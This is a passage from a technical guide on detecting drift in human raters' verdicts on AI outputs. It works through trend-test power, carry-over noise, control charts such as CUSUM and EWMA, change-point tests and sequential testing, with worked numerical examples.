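slope = Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the month, t̄ the average month and y the acceptance rate. The result here is 12/17.5, or 0.69 points a month. If the rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the slope from T equally spaced rounds has a standard error of

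s√(12 / [T(T² − 1)])

If 12 raters each judge 400 cases per round, the variance of one round depends on how much severity, round effects and chance flips vary. With a standard deviation of 4 points for each rater's severity from round to round, a standard deviation of 1.5 points for round effects, and 20% of verdicts flipping by chance between any two rounds, severity contributes 1.33 squared points, round effects 2.25 and flips 0.21. The flip term is 0.10/4,800 rather than 0.20/4,800 because the noise behind flips comes equally from both rounds. The total is 3.8 squared points, so s is about 2 points and the standard error of the slope over six rounds is 0.48. The slope of 0.69 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so these six rounds do not establish a trend.

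| Monthly rounds | Standard error of slope | Smallest detectable drift, per month | Total over the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 4.0 points | 7.9 points |
| 6 | 0.48 | 1.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.47 points | 5.2 points |
| 24 | 0.06 | 0.17 points | 3.8 points |

By fitting a line to all twelve rounds, an analyst could detect a total shift as small as 5.2 points, compared with 7.9 points using only the first and last rounds.

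The table assumes that s is known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the scatter around the line, the smallest detectable drift rises to about 1.8 points a month with six rounds and 0.52 with twelve.

Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, used the same formula to plan wildlife counts. One survey flight a year for five years had only about a 40% chance of detecting a 30% increase in California's sea otters. Gerrodette cautions that such calculations give the minimum number of surveys, because real data rarely meet all the assumptions.

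These estimates assume that all raters drift at the same speed. *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2001) treats the number of people as a separate choice from study length and measurement frequency. If raters' own drift rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points a month, the differences among 12 raters add 0.14 points to the slope's uncertainty, however often they are measured. With twelve rounds, the smallest detectable drift would then be 0.62 points a month instead of 0.47, and extra rounds within the same year could never bring it below 0.40.

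### A longer audit or more rounds

Drift accumulates, so a longer audit gives the line a bigger rise to find. Extra rounds within the same period only average out noise. For T rounds spread evenly over D months, the standard error of the monthly slope is

(s/D)√(12(T − 1) / [T(T + 1)])

Doubling the time span D halves the standard error of the estimated trend, while doubling the number of rounds T within the same span reduces it by less than a third. When the organisation keeps auditing monthly, D and T grow together. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) shows that precision then improves roughly with the length of the record to the power 3/2.

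The next table gives the smallest detectable drift in points a month, with s at 2 points and independent rounds.

| Rounds | Over 5 months | Over 11 months | Over 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Six rounds over eleven months detect a slow trend better than 24 rounds over five months. The rows for two and three rounds are identical because the middle of three equally spaced rounds has a weight of zero in the fitted trend. In *How to Arrange Follow-Up Time-Intervals for Longitudinal Brain MRI Studies*, Müller, Behler and colleagues (2021) call this a paradox of a common medical design, in which patients return for a scan that does not affect the trend. The middle round can still show whether the change was steady.

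Research in other fields has also found an advantage in running studies for longer. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* (Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick, 2024) reports that a 13-year study of ageing with six waves of measurement could have dropped one wave and kept its power to detect differences in people's rates of change by running 12 days longer. In simulations of hawk monitoring, *Survey design for broad-scale, territory-based occupancy monitoring of a raptor* found that power depended most on whether monitoring lasted 10 or 20 years, and that raising the number of visits from two to six did not bring power to 80%.

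Raters also drop out during a long audit. Brandmaier and colleagues cite a return rate of 83% a year in the ageing study. At that rate, about ten of 12 raters would remain after one year and eight after two. Rounds between the first and last preserve some information about the raters who leave.

### Noise that carries over

The formula assumes that each round's error is independent of the errors in earlier rounds. But a news story may influence verdicts for several months, and raters who misread a guideline in March may still misread it in April. Errors that persist like this can produce a run of high rounds followed by a run of low ones, which looks like a trend.

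Weatherhead and colleagues assume a correlation φ between one round's error and the next. In a long record, the slope's standard error grows by a factor of √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is 1.73 when φ is 0.5. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) divides the number of rounds by the ratio under the square root to get a record's effective length, so 60 rounds with φ at 0.5 count as roughly 20. The standard error grows less in a short audit. For twelve rounds the factor is 1.43, which raises the smallest detectable drift from 0.47 to 0.67 points a month. An analyst who ignored the correlation would raise false alarms in about 17% of audits instead of 5%.

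Carry-over also removes much of the benefit of frequent rounds. With φ at 0.5 between neighbouring months, eleven monthly rounds over ten months detect a drift of 0.75 points a month, and six rounds at two-month intervals over the same period do equally well.

Estimating φ is hard. Weatherhead and colleagues give an example from ozone measurements in which a trend would take about 14 years to detect. If φ came from only two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for that figure would run from 9 to 20 years. An organisation planning its first audit has even less data for estimating φ, and should calculate power for several values, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5.

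### A standard that wanders

In a random walk, each month's standard equals last month's plus a random step. The steps have no preferred direction, but the standard can still end up far from where it started. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, found some support for modeling raters this way. Ten people graded 134 essays over four days. A model that started each day's severity from the previous day's level fit their scores better than one that treated the days as unrelated. Most graders stayed fairly stable, but a few shifted noticeably. The study covered only four days, so it can't show how standards behave over a year.

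A line fitted to a random walk can show a trend where none exists. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that time appears to explain about 44% of the variation in a trendless random walk, however long the record, and that a common correction for carry-over only partly removes the bias towards finding a trend. If the raters' shared standard took random steps of 1 point a month, an analyst using s = 2 would find a significant slope in about 36% of twelve-round audits. The problem is smaller if each rater's standard wanders independently, because the movements partly average out across the panel.

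When an alarm of this kind goes off, the raters' standard has moved, typically by about 3 points after eleven months, so retraining may be justified. But there is no reason to expect the standard to keep moving in the same direction.

*Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) shows that standard tests are poor at distinguishing a trend from a random walk. It recommends checking the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares neighbouring residuals (the gaps between the measured rates and the line) and is close to 2 when they are unrelated. A value far below 2 suggests that noise carries over between rounds or that the overseer's standard wanders, though with only twelve rounds the check will miss many such cases.

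### Steps, curves and late baselines

A sudden change can also look like drift. Suppose a new screen layout raises acceptance by 5 points halfway through a twelve-round audit and nothing else changes. The fitted slope would average 0.63 points a month, almost four standard errors from zero. If the analyst knows the date of the change, adding a step to the model removes this bias, but the smallest detectable drift doubles to 0.95 points a month. If the change instead comes a quarter of the way through, the smallest detectable drift rises to 0.71 points a month.

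Weatherhead and colleagues recommend measuring the step separately, for example by running the old and new instruments side by side. In one of their calculations, a step of unknown size made the slope's standard error 1.8 times as large, and good outside information about the step reduced this to 1.2 times. An organisation that must change its screen could, for one round, show each rater a random half of the fixed cases in the old layout and the other half in the new one.

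There is less reason to run a longer audit when the change slows over time. If leniency rises towards a limit of 6 points, starting at 2 points a month and then slowing, about two-thirds of the rise could occur in the first three months. In that case, twelve monthly rounds would detect a slope with 79% power. Extending the audit to 24 rounds would leave the power at about 80%, because a straight line fits the long flat stretch badly. The slope fitted over 24 rounds, 0.17 points a month, would also greatly understate the early speed. Comparing later rounds with the baseline describes such a change better than a line does.

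Nobody knows what shape the trend will take. Chen and colleagues found that harshness on Chatbot Arena had risen by 6.5 points after seven months and by 17.8 points after fifteen, so the rise sped up somewhat. They leave open whether it will level off as AI models improve more slowly. Brandmaier and colleagues recommend measuring at four or more points in time to detect a curve.

The audit can also start too late. If raters had already drifted for six months at a steady 1 point a month, the slope would still be correct, but the total shift since training would be 6 points larger than the audit showed. In the example that levels off at 6 points, an audit that began six months late would have only 0.8 points left to find. Its nearly flat line would be accurate for the period it covered but would miss most of the drift since training. The baseline should therefore come as soon as possible after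 training.

### Three ways to spend the same verdicts

Twelve monthly rounds of 4,800 verdicts total 57,600. The organisation could instead collect them in a few large rounds or many small ones, or collect most of them at the beginning and end.

If drift is perfectly steady, measurements are best placed at the start and end of the study period. Brandmaier and colleagues show that six measurements over three years give the most precise slope when three come at the start and three at the end. *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Slopes in Cluster Randomized Trials* likewise found slightly more power when intermediate measurements moved towards one end than when they were evenly spaced.

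The right plan for an audit depends on the source of the noise. The next table gives the smallest detectable drift over eleven months, in points a month, under three assumptions about the noise. In the first column of figures, a round's error variance is inversely proportional to its number of verdicts. In the second, every round has a new error of 2 points, regardless of its size. In the third, all rounds within about a month share that error.

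| Plan | Noise falls with more verdicts | New noise each round | Noise shared for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds of 14,400, evenly spaced | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Twelve monthly rounds of 4,800 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 48 rounds of 1,200, about weekly | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Twelve rounds of 4,800: four weekly at each end, four between | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Large rounds work well only if most of the noise comes from individual verdicts, but in the breakdown of s above, flips contribute only about 0.2 of the 3.8 squared points. Many small rounds are much better if the noise changes weekly, and not much worse if it lasts a month. But raters who see the same cases every week will remember them, so each small round would use a different quarter of the 400 cases, in rotation. The analyst would then have to allow for differences in difficulty between the quarters.

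Concentrating rounds at the start and end of the audit is riskier than spacing them evenly, because a single news story could affect all four opening rounds and leave the baseline reflecting an unusual month. Monthly rounds are a sensible default until the organisation knows how long the noise in its verdicts lasts. Adding a second baseline round several weeks after the first would gain some of the advantage of concentrating rounds at the ends, with little risk.

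### The cost of learning late

Running rounds less often requires fewer verdicts but delays the result. Gerrodette calculated this tradeoff for an otter population growing by 5% a year. Surveying every three years instead of every year would halve the number of surveys needed from eight to four, but detection would take nine years instead of seven, and the population would by then have grown by 55% instead of 41%.

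The same trade-off applies to raters. Suppose they become 1 point more lenient each month and s is 2 points. In the earlier example of 50,000 answers a month, each point of leniency cost $5,000 a month. The table shows the shortest audit with at least 80% power. It assumes a single test at the end, because testing after every round needs a different method.

| Time between rounds | Rounds needed | Verdicts | Months until the test | Shift by then | Losses by then |
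|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 38,400 | 7 | 7 points | $122,500 |
| 2 months | 5 | 24,000 | 8 | 8 points | $160,000 |
| 3 months | 4 | 19,200 | 9 | 9 points | $202,500 |

Quarterly rounds save 19,200 verdicts and add $80,000 in losses, so they are worthwhile only if a verdict costs more than about $4.17. Losses grow with the square of the delay, because the shift keeps growing while the organisation waits.

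A slow drift can become large enough to justify action long before the trend is statistically significant. In that example, retraining was worthwhile once the shift exceeded 3 points. A drift of half a point a month reaches that level in six months, but monthly rounds need eleven months to detect it with 80% power, by which time the shift is 5.5 points. To detect it within six months, the organisation would have to reduce s from 2 points to below 1, mainly by adding raters and limiting round effects.

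## Control charts and change-point tests for continuing audits

A trend test gives its result once, after a planned number of rounds. An organisation that looks at every month's result needs a rule for when to act. Control charts provide such rules. Walter Shewhart drew up the first in 1924, and factories use them to monitor production. The analyst decides how often false alarms may occur, sets the limits to match, and prefers the chart that then detects a real shift soonest. (An e-process instead caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm.)

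### Three charts on one series

Suppose the raters accepted 60% of the fixed cases at baseline, and the acceptance rate in a single round has a standard error of 2 percentage points, as in the breakdown for 12 raters and 400 cases. The organisation is worried about leniency, so its charts test only for a rise. Each chart below has limits that give one false alarm every 60 rounds on average, or every five years if audits are monthly.

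A Shewhart chart uses only the current round's data. It triggers an alarm when that round's acceptance rate is more than 2.13 standard errors above the baseline (here, above 64.3%).

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small deviations. After each round, the analyst updates a running total C:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + y(t) − 60 − K)

where y is the acceptance rate and K is an allowance that the analyst subtracts each time. The allowance pulls the total down while nothing has changed, and the total restarts from zero whenever it would become negative. K should be half the shift that the chart is meant to detect. For a shift of 1 point, K is 0.5 points, or 0.25 standard errors. The alarm sounds when C exceeds 7.2 points, or 3.61 standard errors.

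The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is an average in which older rounds count for less:

z(t) = λy(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1)

The moving average starts at the baseline of 60%. λ is usually between 0.05 and 0.3, and smaller values suit smaller shifts. With λ at 0.2, the latest round has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. In the long run, the moving average has a standard error of 2 × √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.67 points. A limit 1.75 of these standard errors above the baseline, at 61.2%, gives the required interval between false alarms.

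| Month | Acceptance rate | CUSUM total | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.5 | 60.2% |
| 2 | 58% | 0 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 59.8% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.5 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 59% | 0 | 59.8% |
| 6 | 62% | 1.5 | 60.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 4.0 | 60.8% |
| 8 | 61% | 4.5 | 60.9% |
| 9 | 64% | 8.0 (alarm) | 61.5% (alarm) |
| 10 | 62% | 9.5 | 61.6% |

No month exceeds 64.3%, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm. The other two raise one in month 9, because every rate from month 6 onwards is above the baseline. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, places the change in the round after the total was last at zero, which is month 6 here.

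### Calculating the average run length

The average run length is the mean number of rounds before an alarm. For Shewhart's chart, it is one divided by the probability of an alarm in each round, because that probability is constant and rounds are independent. With a limit of 2.13 standard errors and no shift, the probability is 1 in 60. If acceptance rises by half a standard error, or 1 point, a round crosses the limit when it is more than 1.63 standard errors above the new average. This happens in 5.2% of rounds, so the alarm takes about 19 rounds on average.

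The CUSUM is harder because its total depends on earlier rounds. David Siegmund's approximation handles this with a formula. Measure everything in standard errors of one round, and let δ be the shift, k the allowance and h the threshold. Then, with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166,

average run length ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²)

If Δ is zero, the result is b². The total moves in jumps, so it goes past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it, and the constant 1.166 corrects for this.

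In the example, k is 0.25 and h is 3.61, so b is 4.776. Without a shift, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives (10.89 − 2.39 − 1)/0.125, or 60 rounds. With a shift of half a standard error, Δ is +0.25 and the formula gives (0.09 + 2.39 − 1)/0.125, or about 12 rounds. The CUSUM detects the 1-point shift about seven months earlier than Shewhart's chart, with the same rate of false alarms.

The approximation agrees well with exact results. For an allowance of 0.25, Bourazas lists exact thresholds of 3.340 for one false alarm per 50 rounds and 4.418 for one per 100. Putting these thresholds into the formula gives 50.1 and 100.2 rounds.

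Simulation provides another check. A computer draws random acceptance rates, updates the total until it crosses the threshold, records the number of rounds and repeats this thousands of times. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, did this for a chart that combines several measurements into one running total. They set the limits for a false alarm every 200 rounds and tested a shift of half a standard error. The formula gave an average of 21.72 rounds to detection, and the simulation gave 21.67. But the standard deviation of the simulated run lengths was 17.65 rounds, so a single audit could easily take twice the average.

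False alarms are just as irregular. On a Shewhart chart with an average run length of 60 rounds, half of all false alarms come within 41 rounds, and there is an 18% chance of one in the first year.

### Larger shifts and shifts in both directions

The next table gives the average number of rounds to an alarm for the three charts, each set to give one false alarm per 60 rounds on average. It assumes the shift is sudden and already present when the chart starts. The moving-average values are numerical approximations. The CUSUM values for large shifts include a small correction because Siegmund's formula underestimates the number of rounds there.

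| Shift | Shewhart | CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (0.5 standard errors) | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 points (1 standard error) | 7.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 points (2 standard errors) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 6 points (3 standard errors) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Shewhart's chart is best for large shifts because it doesn't dilute the latest round with earlier ones. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) supports the common advice to run it alongside one of the other two, and says that Shewhart's chart is usually better for temporary shifts. In an audit, a news story that influences one round would cause such a shift. An organisation that runs two charts should widen the limits of both, since either can raise a false alarm.

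The moving average looks better than the CUSUM in this table, although Bourazas cites a proof that no chart can beat a CUSUM whose allowance is half the true shift when the shift begins at the worst possible moment. A moving average may be low when the raters become more lenient, and then has to climb back first. If it starts 1.2 points below the baseline, it needs about 13 rounds to detect a 1-point shift. The CUSUM's total can't fall below zero, so its average delay never exceeds 12 rounds. In practice the two charts perform similarly, and the choice of limits matters much more.

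A chart for leniency is nearly blind to severity, so most organisations need a second CUSUM that adds up deviations below the baseline. The alarm rates of the two charts add:

1/(combined run length) = 1/(run length upwards) + 1/(run length downwards)

Two charts that each raise a false alarm every 60 rounds would together raise one every 30. To keep the combined interval at 60 rounds, each chart needs an interval of 120 and a threshold of about 4.7 standard errors. A 1-point shift then takes 16 rounds to detect on average, compared with 32 on a two-sided Shewhart chart.

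### Why factory settings suit monthly audits poorly

Factories commonly set Shewhart limits at three standard errors on either side of the baseline. With normally distributed errors, an unchanged process crosses them once in 370 rounds on average. This would mean a false alarm about every two weeks for a machine sampled hourly, but only about every 31 years for a monthly audit.

Three-sigma limits are slow to detect small shifts. In this audit, they would take 155 rounds on average, or 13 years, to detect a 1-point shift in acceptance, and 44 rounds to detect a 2-point shift. Bourazas shows that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with a threshold of zero and an allowance equal to the limit. Three-sigma limits are therefore ideal for a shift of six standard errors, or 12 points in this audit.

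Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research uses average run lengths of 200 or 370, but they advise choosing a value that suits the application and the consequences of false and missed alarms. They cite a study of monthly mosquito counts that allowed one false signal per 120 months. In the earlier example, each point of leniency cost $5,000 a month. Raising a one-sided CUSUM's interval between false alarms from 60 to 370 rounds would prevent roughly one false alarm every six years, but it would lengthen the average delay in detecting a 1-point shift from 12 to 24 months and add about $59,000 to the cost of that shift. The shorter interval is better unless an investigation is very expensive or real shifts are very rare.

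The p-chart, the usual chart for proportions, has the opposite problem because it assumes that all verdicts in a round are independent. Under that assumption, 4,800 verdicts have a standard error of only 0.7 points, and the three-sigma limits are 2.1 points from the baseline. But raters' severity and round effects make the real standard error 2 points. About 29% of rounds would therefore cross the limits without any lasting shift, a false alarm every three or four months. The analyst should calculate limits from the variation between whole rounds, as the charts above do.

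Some organisations add run rules to a Shewhart chart to make it more sensitive. Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues (2011), in *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, list several, including an alarm when seven consecutive points fall on the same side of the baseline and another when two of three consecutive points are more than two standard errors from it. Each rule adds false alarms. Without a shift, a round is equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, so a run of seven on one side occurs once in 127 rounds on average. Adding only this rule to three-sigma limits shortens the average interval between false alarms from 370 rounds to about 95. That might still be acceptable for a monthly audit, but a CUSUM accumulates the same evidence of a persistent shift more efficiently. The list also includes any noticeable non-random pattern, a rule whose false-alarm rate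 can't be calculated because it depends on who is reading the chart.

### Gradual drift

The table of run lengths assumes a sudden shift, but standards may change slowly. If acceptance rose by half a percentage point a month, without noise, the rate would first cross the Shewhart limit of 64.3% in month 9, while the CUSUM and the moving average would raise an alarm in month 6.

Noise narrows this gap, because one unusually high round can set off Shewhart's chart. With a standard error of 2 points, Shewhart's chart and the CUSUM both take about six months on average to raise an alarm. The CUSUM is more dependable, raising an alarm within seven months in about 85% of audits, compared with about 72% for Shewhart's chart. Its advantage grows when the drift is slower, because small deviations then persist for longer before any single round stands out.

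The charts detect the drift in six or seven months, whereas the trend test needed eleven for the same drift. Part of the difference arises because the charts test for a shift in only one direction and have a higher risk of a false alarm. They also assume that the analyst knows the baseline exactly.

### Limits from a few baseline rounds

In a real audit, the baseline is itself an estimate. If the organisation averages four baseline rounds, the estimate has a standard error of 1 point. If it is 1 point too low, every later round looks too lenient by half of a single round's standard error, and the CUSUM raises a false alarm after 12 rounds on average instead of 60. If it is 1 point too high, a real 1-point rise in leniency only brings the rates level with the baseline, and detection takes 60 rounds instead of 12. Averaging 16 baseline rounds reduces the typical error to half a point, but a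 baseline that is half a point too low would still shorten the average time between false alarms to about 23 rounds.

The standard error of a round is also uncertain. An estimate from six rounds is typically wrong by about 30%. If it is 30% too low, three-sigma limits are actually 2.1-sigma limits, and false alarms come every 28 rounds instead of every 370. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that a chart with estimated limits needs an impractically large baseline to perform as if the true values were known. Unlike many factories, an audit can also estimate the noise from its parts, for example by comparing raters within a round and repeating cases a few days apart. But the analyst should still calculate run lengths for several plausible baselines.

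Self-starting charts update the baseline after every round without an alarm, so they need very few rounds to begin. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that these charts rely on strict assumptions and that their performance depends on the early estimates. In an audit, they may also absorb slow drift into the baseline. Routine updates to a chart's limits carry the same risk. A factory may reasonably update its limits when a process has changed, but an organisation that wants to know whether its raters have drifted from their original standard should keep that standard as the reference.

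False alarms are more frequent when noise carries over from one round to the next. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 200 rounds raised one every 38 when neighbouring rounds had a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each round from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors, which requires a good estimate of the correlation. An organisation with only a year of rounds can't estimate the correlation well, so it should set a higher threshold and treat the stated run length as approximate.

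Greater noise can also trigger a chart. Bourazas calculates that doubling the standard deviation would reduce the same 200 rounds to about 15, even with no shift in the average. If raters leave the panel, the analyst should therefore divide each round's deviation by that round's standard error before adding it to the total.

### Testing for a past change

Control charts are for making decisions as results arrive. An analyst who already has two years of audit rounds and wants to know whether and when standards changed needs a retrospective change-point test.

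The test compares two descriptions of the whole series. In one, all rounds share the same average. In the other, the average changes once, at an unknown date. For every possible date, the analyst calculates how much more probable the observed rates are under the second description than under the first. This is the likelihood ratio, and the date with the largest ratio is the estimated change point. Sinharay (2017), in *Some Remarks on Applications of Tests for Detecting a Change Point*, explains that with normally distributed data, the test amounts to finding the largest of a set of ordinary two-sample t-statistics:

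t(j) = √(j(n − j)/n) × |average after round j − average up to round j| / s(j)

where n is the number of rounds and s(j) is the standard deviation within the two parts.

In the ten-month series, the split with the largest difference is after month 5. The earlier months average 59.8% and the later ones 62.4%, and an ordinary t-test gives t = 3.36 and p = 0.01. That p-value would be valid if the analyst had chosen the split in advance, for example because a new guideline took effect in month 6. But the analyst chose it from nine possible splits because it showed the largest difference, and at least one split usually looks impressive by chance.

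The test therefore needs a higher threshold. For 50 observations and a 5% false-alarm rate, Sinharay gives 3.16, compared with 2.01 for an ordinary t-test. A Bonferroni correction, which treats the 49 possible splits as separate tests, would require 3.50. That is stricter than necessary because neighbouring splits share most of their data. For 15 observations the threshold is 3.36, and for ten it is higher still, so the change in the example is not significant. The CUSUM raised an alarm on the same data because the analyst had supplied the baseline and the noise, and the chart tested only for a shift towards leniency.

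These thresholds are for a single analysis of a finished series. An analyst who repeats the test after each new round needs thresholds that control the average run length instead. Sinharay argues that an earlier study of an international language test used the wrong kind of threshold for its analysis.

Sinharay applied the change-point test to the average SAT Critical Reading scores for 2000 to 2015. The statistic was 7.65, above the 1% threshold of 4.28, and the estimated change point was 2006. That date is plausible because the College Board had revised the SAT in 2005. But the scores had been rising before 2006 and fell afterwards, so a single step between two stable averages describes them poorly.

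Raters who drift would cause the same problem. In a steady trend without noise, the later rounds exceed the earlier ones by the same average amount wherever the analyst splits the series. The factor √(j(n − j)/n) is largest in the middle, so the test places the change point there. An organisation could then blame an event halfway through the audit for a drift that began on the first day. Before looking for a cause, the analyst should plot the rates and compare how well a step and a straight line fit them.

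Even when a change was sudden, its date is often uncertain. In a long record, a 95% interval extends roughly 11/δ² rounds in each direction, where δ is the shift in standard errors of one round. For a 4-point shift in the running example, that is about three months either way, and the estimated date is exactly right about 64% of the time. For a 2-point shift, it is about eleven months either way, and the date is exactly right about 28% of the time. For a 1-point shift, the interval spans several years, so the estimated date is useless. The alarm date can't be used instead, because it includes the delay before the chart signalled.

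### Charts in examinations

Examination bodies have used control charts on human scoring, but few results have been published. The fullest account comes from Maryland, which once tested all pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8 on tasks scored by people. Each year, the current scorers re-marked papers that a different group had marked the year before. Schafer and colleagues describe how, from 2001, a university centre charted the differences between the two groups, along with many other statistics, and sent only the out-of-range results to the state's technical advisers. The work cost less than $20,000.

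Schafer and colleagues show five out-of-range results from 2001, which concern test scores and measurement quality, not the scorers. The advisers treated these results as reasons to look more closely. They welcomed an unusually low share of third-grade writing scores at the bottom of the scale as a sign of better education, took no action on a small, isolated rise in measurement error, and decided to keep watching a jump in top science scores. They found no explanation for unusually large differences between versions of the third-grade mathematics test.

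The three-sigma limits on these charts came from only a few earlier years of data, starting in 1996. With limits calculated from five points, a new point from an unchanged process falls outside them about 5% of the time, not 0.27%. Maryland tracked 11 kinds of scorer statistic for 18 combinations of grade and subject, which made nearly 200 charts. Limits from five points would therefore produce about ten false alarms a year among the scorer charts alone. Asking experts to review each alarm was sensible, but it could not show how many real shifts the charts had missed.

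Other work has mostly proposed or demonstrated methods. *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* (Omar) introduced Shewhart charts for both the average and the spread of ratings in live testing programmes. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) extended monitoring to speaking tests scored by both people and software. *Quality Control for Scoring Tests Administered in Continuous Mode* (Allalouf, Gutentag and Baumer, 2017) recommends a monthly Shewhart chart of scores for tests that run throughout the year. Because the candidates are new each month, a shift on this chart could come from the candidates or from the scoring, an ambiguity that an audit with fixed cases avoids.

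A Shewhart chart is a reasonable choice for a testing body that mainly fears large errors, such as a wrong answer key. A CUSUM is the better default for detecting slow drift in human standards. According to Donoghue and Sgammato, if scoring has changed too much between two occasions, a testing body can treat the question as a new one or drop it from the results. An AI developer that has already trained a model on the shifted verdicts cannot remove their influence so easily, so developers have a reason to accept more false alarms in return for an earlier warning.

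## Checking the results after every round without excess false alarms

An organisation that runs a CUSUM accepts that false alarms will recur and chooses only how often. That is reasonable if an alarm merely leads someone to look at the verdicts more closely. If an alarm would lead to discarding training data or telling customers that approvals were unreliable, the organisation may prefer to cap the probability of ever raising a false one. A 5% test caps that probability for a single look at the data, but not if the analyst repeats the test every month.

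### How repeated testing multiplies false alarms

Suppose the analyst knows the baseline exactly and tests the acceptance rate from each monthly round against it at the 5% level. If nothing has shifted and the rounds have independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm in 12 months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the baseline is instead a single earlier round, as noisy as the others, all twelve comparisons share its error and the probability falls to about 32%.

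The analyst could also average all the rounds so far and test that average every month. Most later tests add little to the chance of a false alarm because they mostly reuse earlier data. In month 12, for example, eleven-twelfths of the data were already in the previous month's test, and the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.96. Even so, the probability of at least one false alarm in 12 tests is about 21%, four times the intended rate.

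Each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated researchers who ran a t-test after every new pair of observations and stopped at the first significant result. By 25 observations per group, more than a quarter had found an effect that did not exist. With no limit on the data, a false alarm is eventually certain. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the estimated size of real effects.

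### A planned schedule of looks

Medical researchers have long faced this problem because they want to end a trial as soon as a treatment clearly works. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note in which McPherson explained the problem to doctors. He showed that checking the data ten times as they accumulate raises a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that using a significance threshold of 1.07% at each check brings the rate back to 5%. For 12 checks, the threshold is about 0.97%.

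The analyst can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the looks. Stuart Pocock's rule uses the same significance threshold every time, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's leaves most of the 5% for the end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the thresholds for five looks: 1.58% at each look under Pocock's rule, and 0.0005% at the first look rising to 4.17% at the last under O'Brien and Fleming's.

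O'Brien and Fleming's rule is easy to apply by hand because it amounts to a fixed limit on a running total, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains. In the running example, each round has a standard error of 2 points. For 12 monthly looks, the analyst adds up each month's deviation from the baseline and raises an alarm if the total passes 14.5 points in either direction. The ten-month series that set off the CUSUM in month 9 totals only 11 points by month 10, so it would not yet have triggered this rule.

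Rounds do not always happen on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed spending functions, which fix in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm rate the analyst may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. If the organisation skips a round, the analyst recalculates the remaining thresholds and the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. This guarantee fails if the timing depends on the results, for example if the analyst adds a look because last month's observed rate seemed high.

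An organisation that has fixed its last round can use a method from *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) to test for a shift after any earlier round. The method tracks the probability that the final test will be significant, given the results so far and assuming that nothing has shifted. Koning and van Meer prove that this probability can serve as a valid test result at any time, with no loss of power at the planned end. They also describe an older rule that stops once the probability exceeds a limit γ, which raises the false-alarm rate to at most the final test's level divided by γ. With a final test at 4.75% and γ at 0.95, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

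Suppose that after nine of 12 rounds the average acceptance rate is 2.2 points above the baseline. Even if the last three rounds showed only chance variation around the baseline, the final test would be significant with 96% probability, so the organisation can stop. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) set the limit for stopping by simulation and report that about 2% more data makes up for the lost power.

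### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

An e-process needs neither a schedule nor a last round. Imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and, before each repeated verdict, stakes a share λ of the money on a flip towards acceptable. Let D be +1 for such a flip, −1 for a flip towards unacceptable and 0 for an unchanged verdict. The update rule is

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λD)

If the rater's standard has not moved, the two kinds of flip are equally likely and the bet is fair. The bettor may learn from past verdicts when choosing λ but must choose it before seeing the next one. With λ at 0.25, six verdicts might go like this:

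| Verdict compared with baseline | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | $1.00 |
| Now acceptable | 1.25 | $1.25 |
| Now acceptable | 1.25 | $1.56 |
| Now unacceptable | 0.75 | $1.17 |
| Now acceptable | 1.25 | $1.46 |
| Now acceptable | 1.25 | $1.83 |

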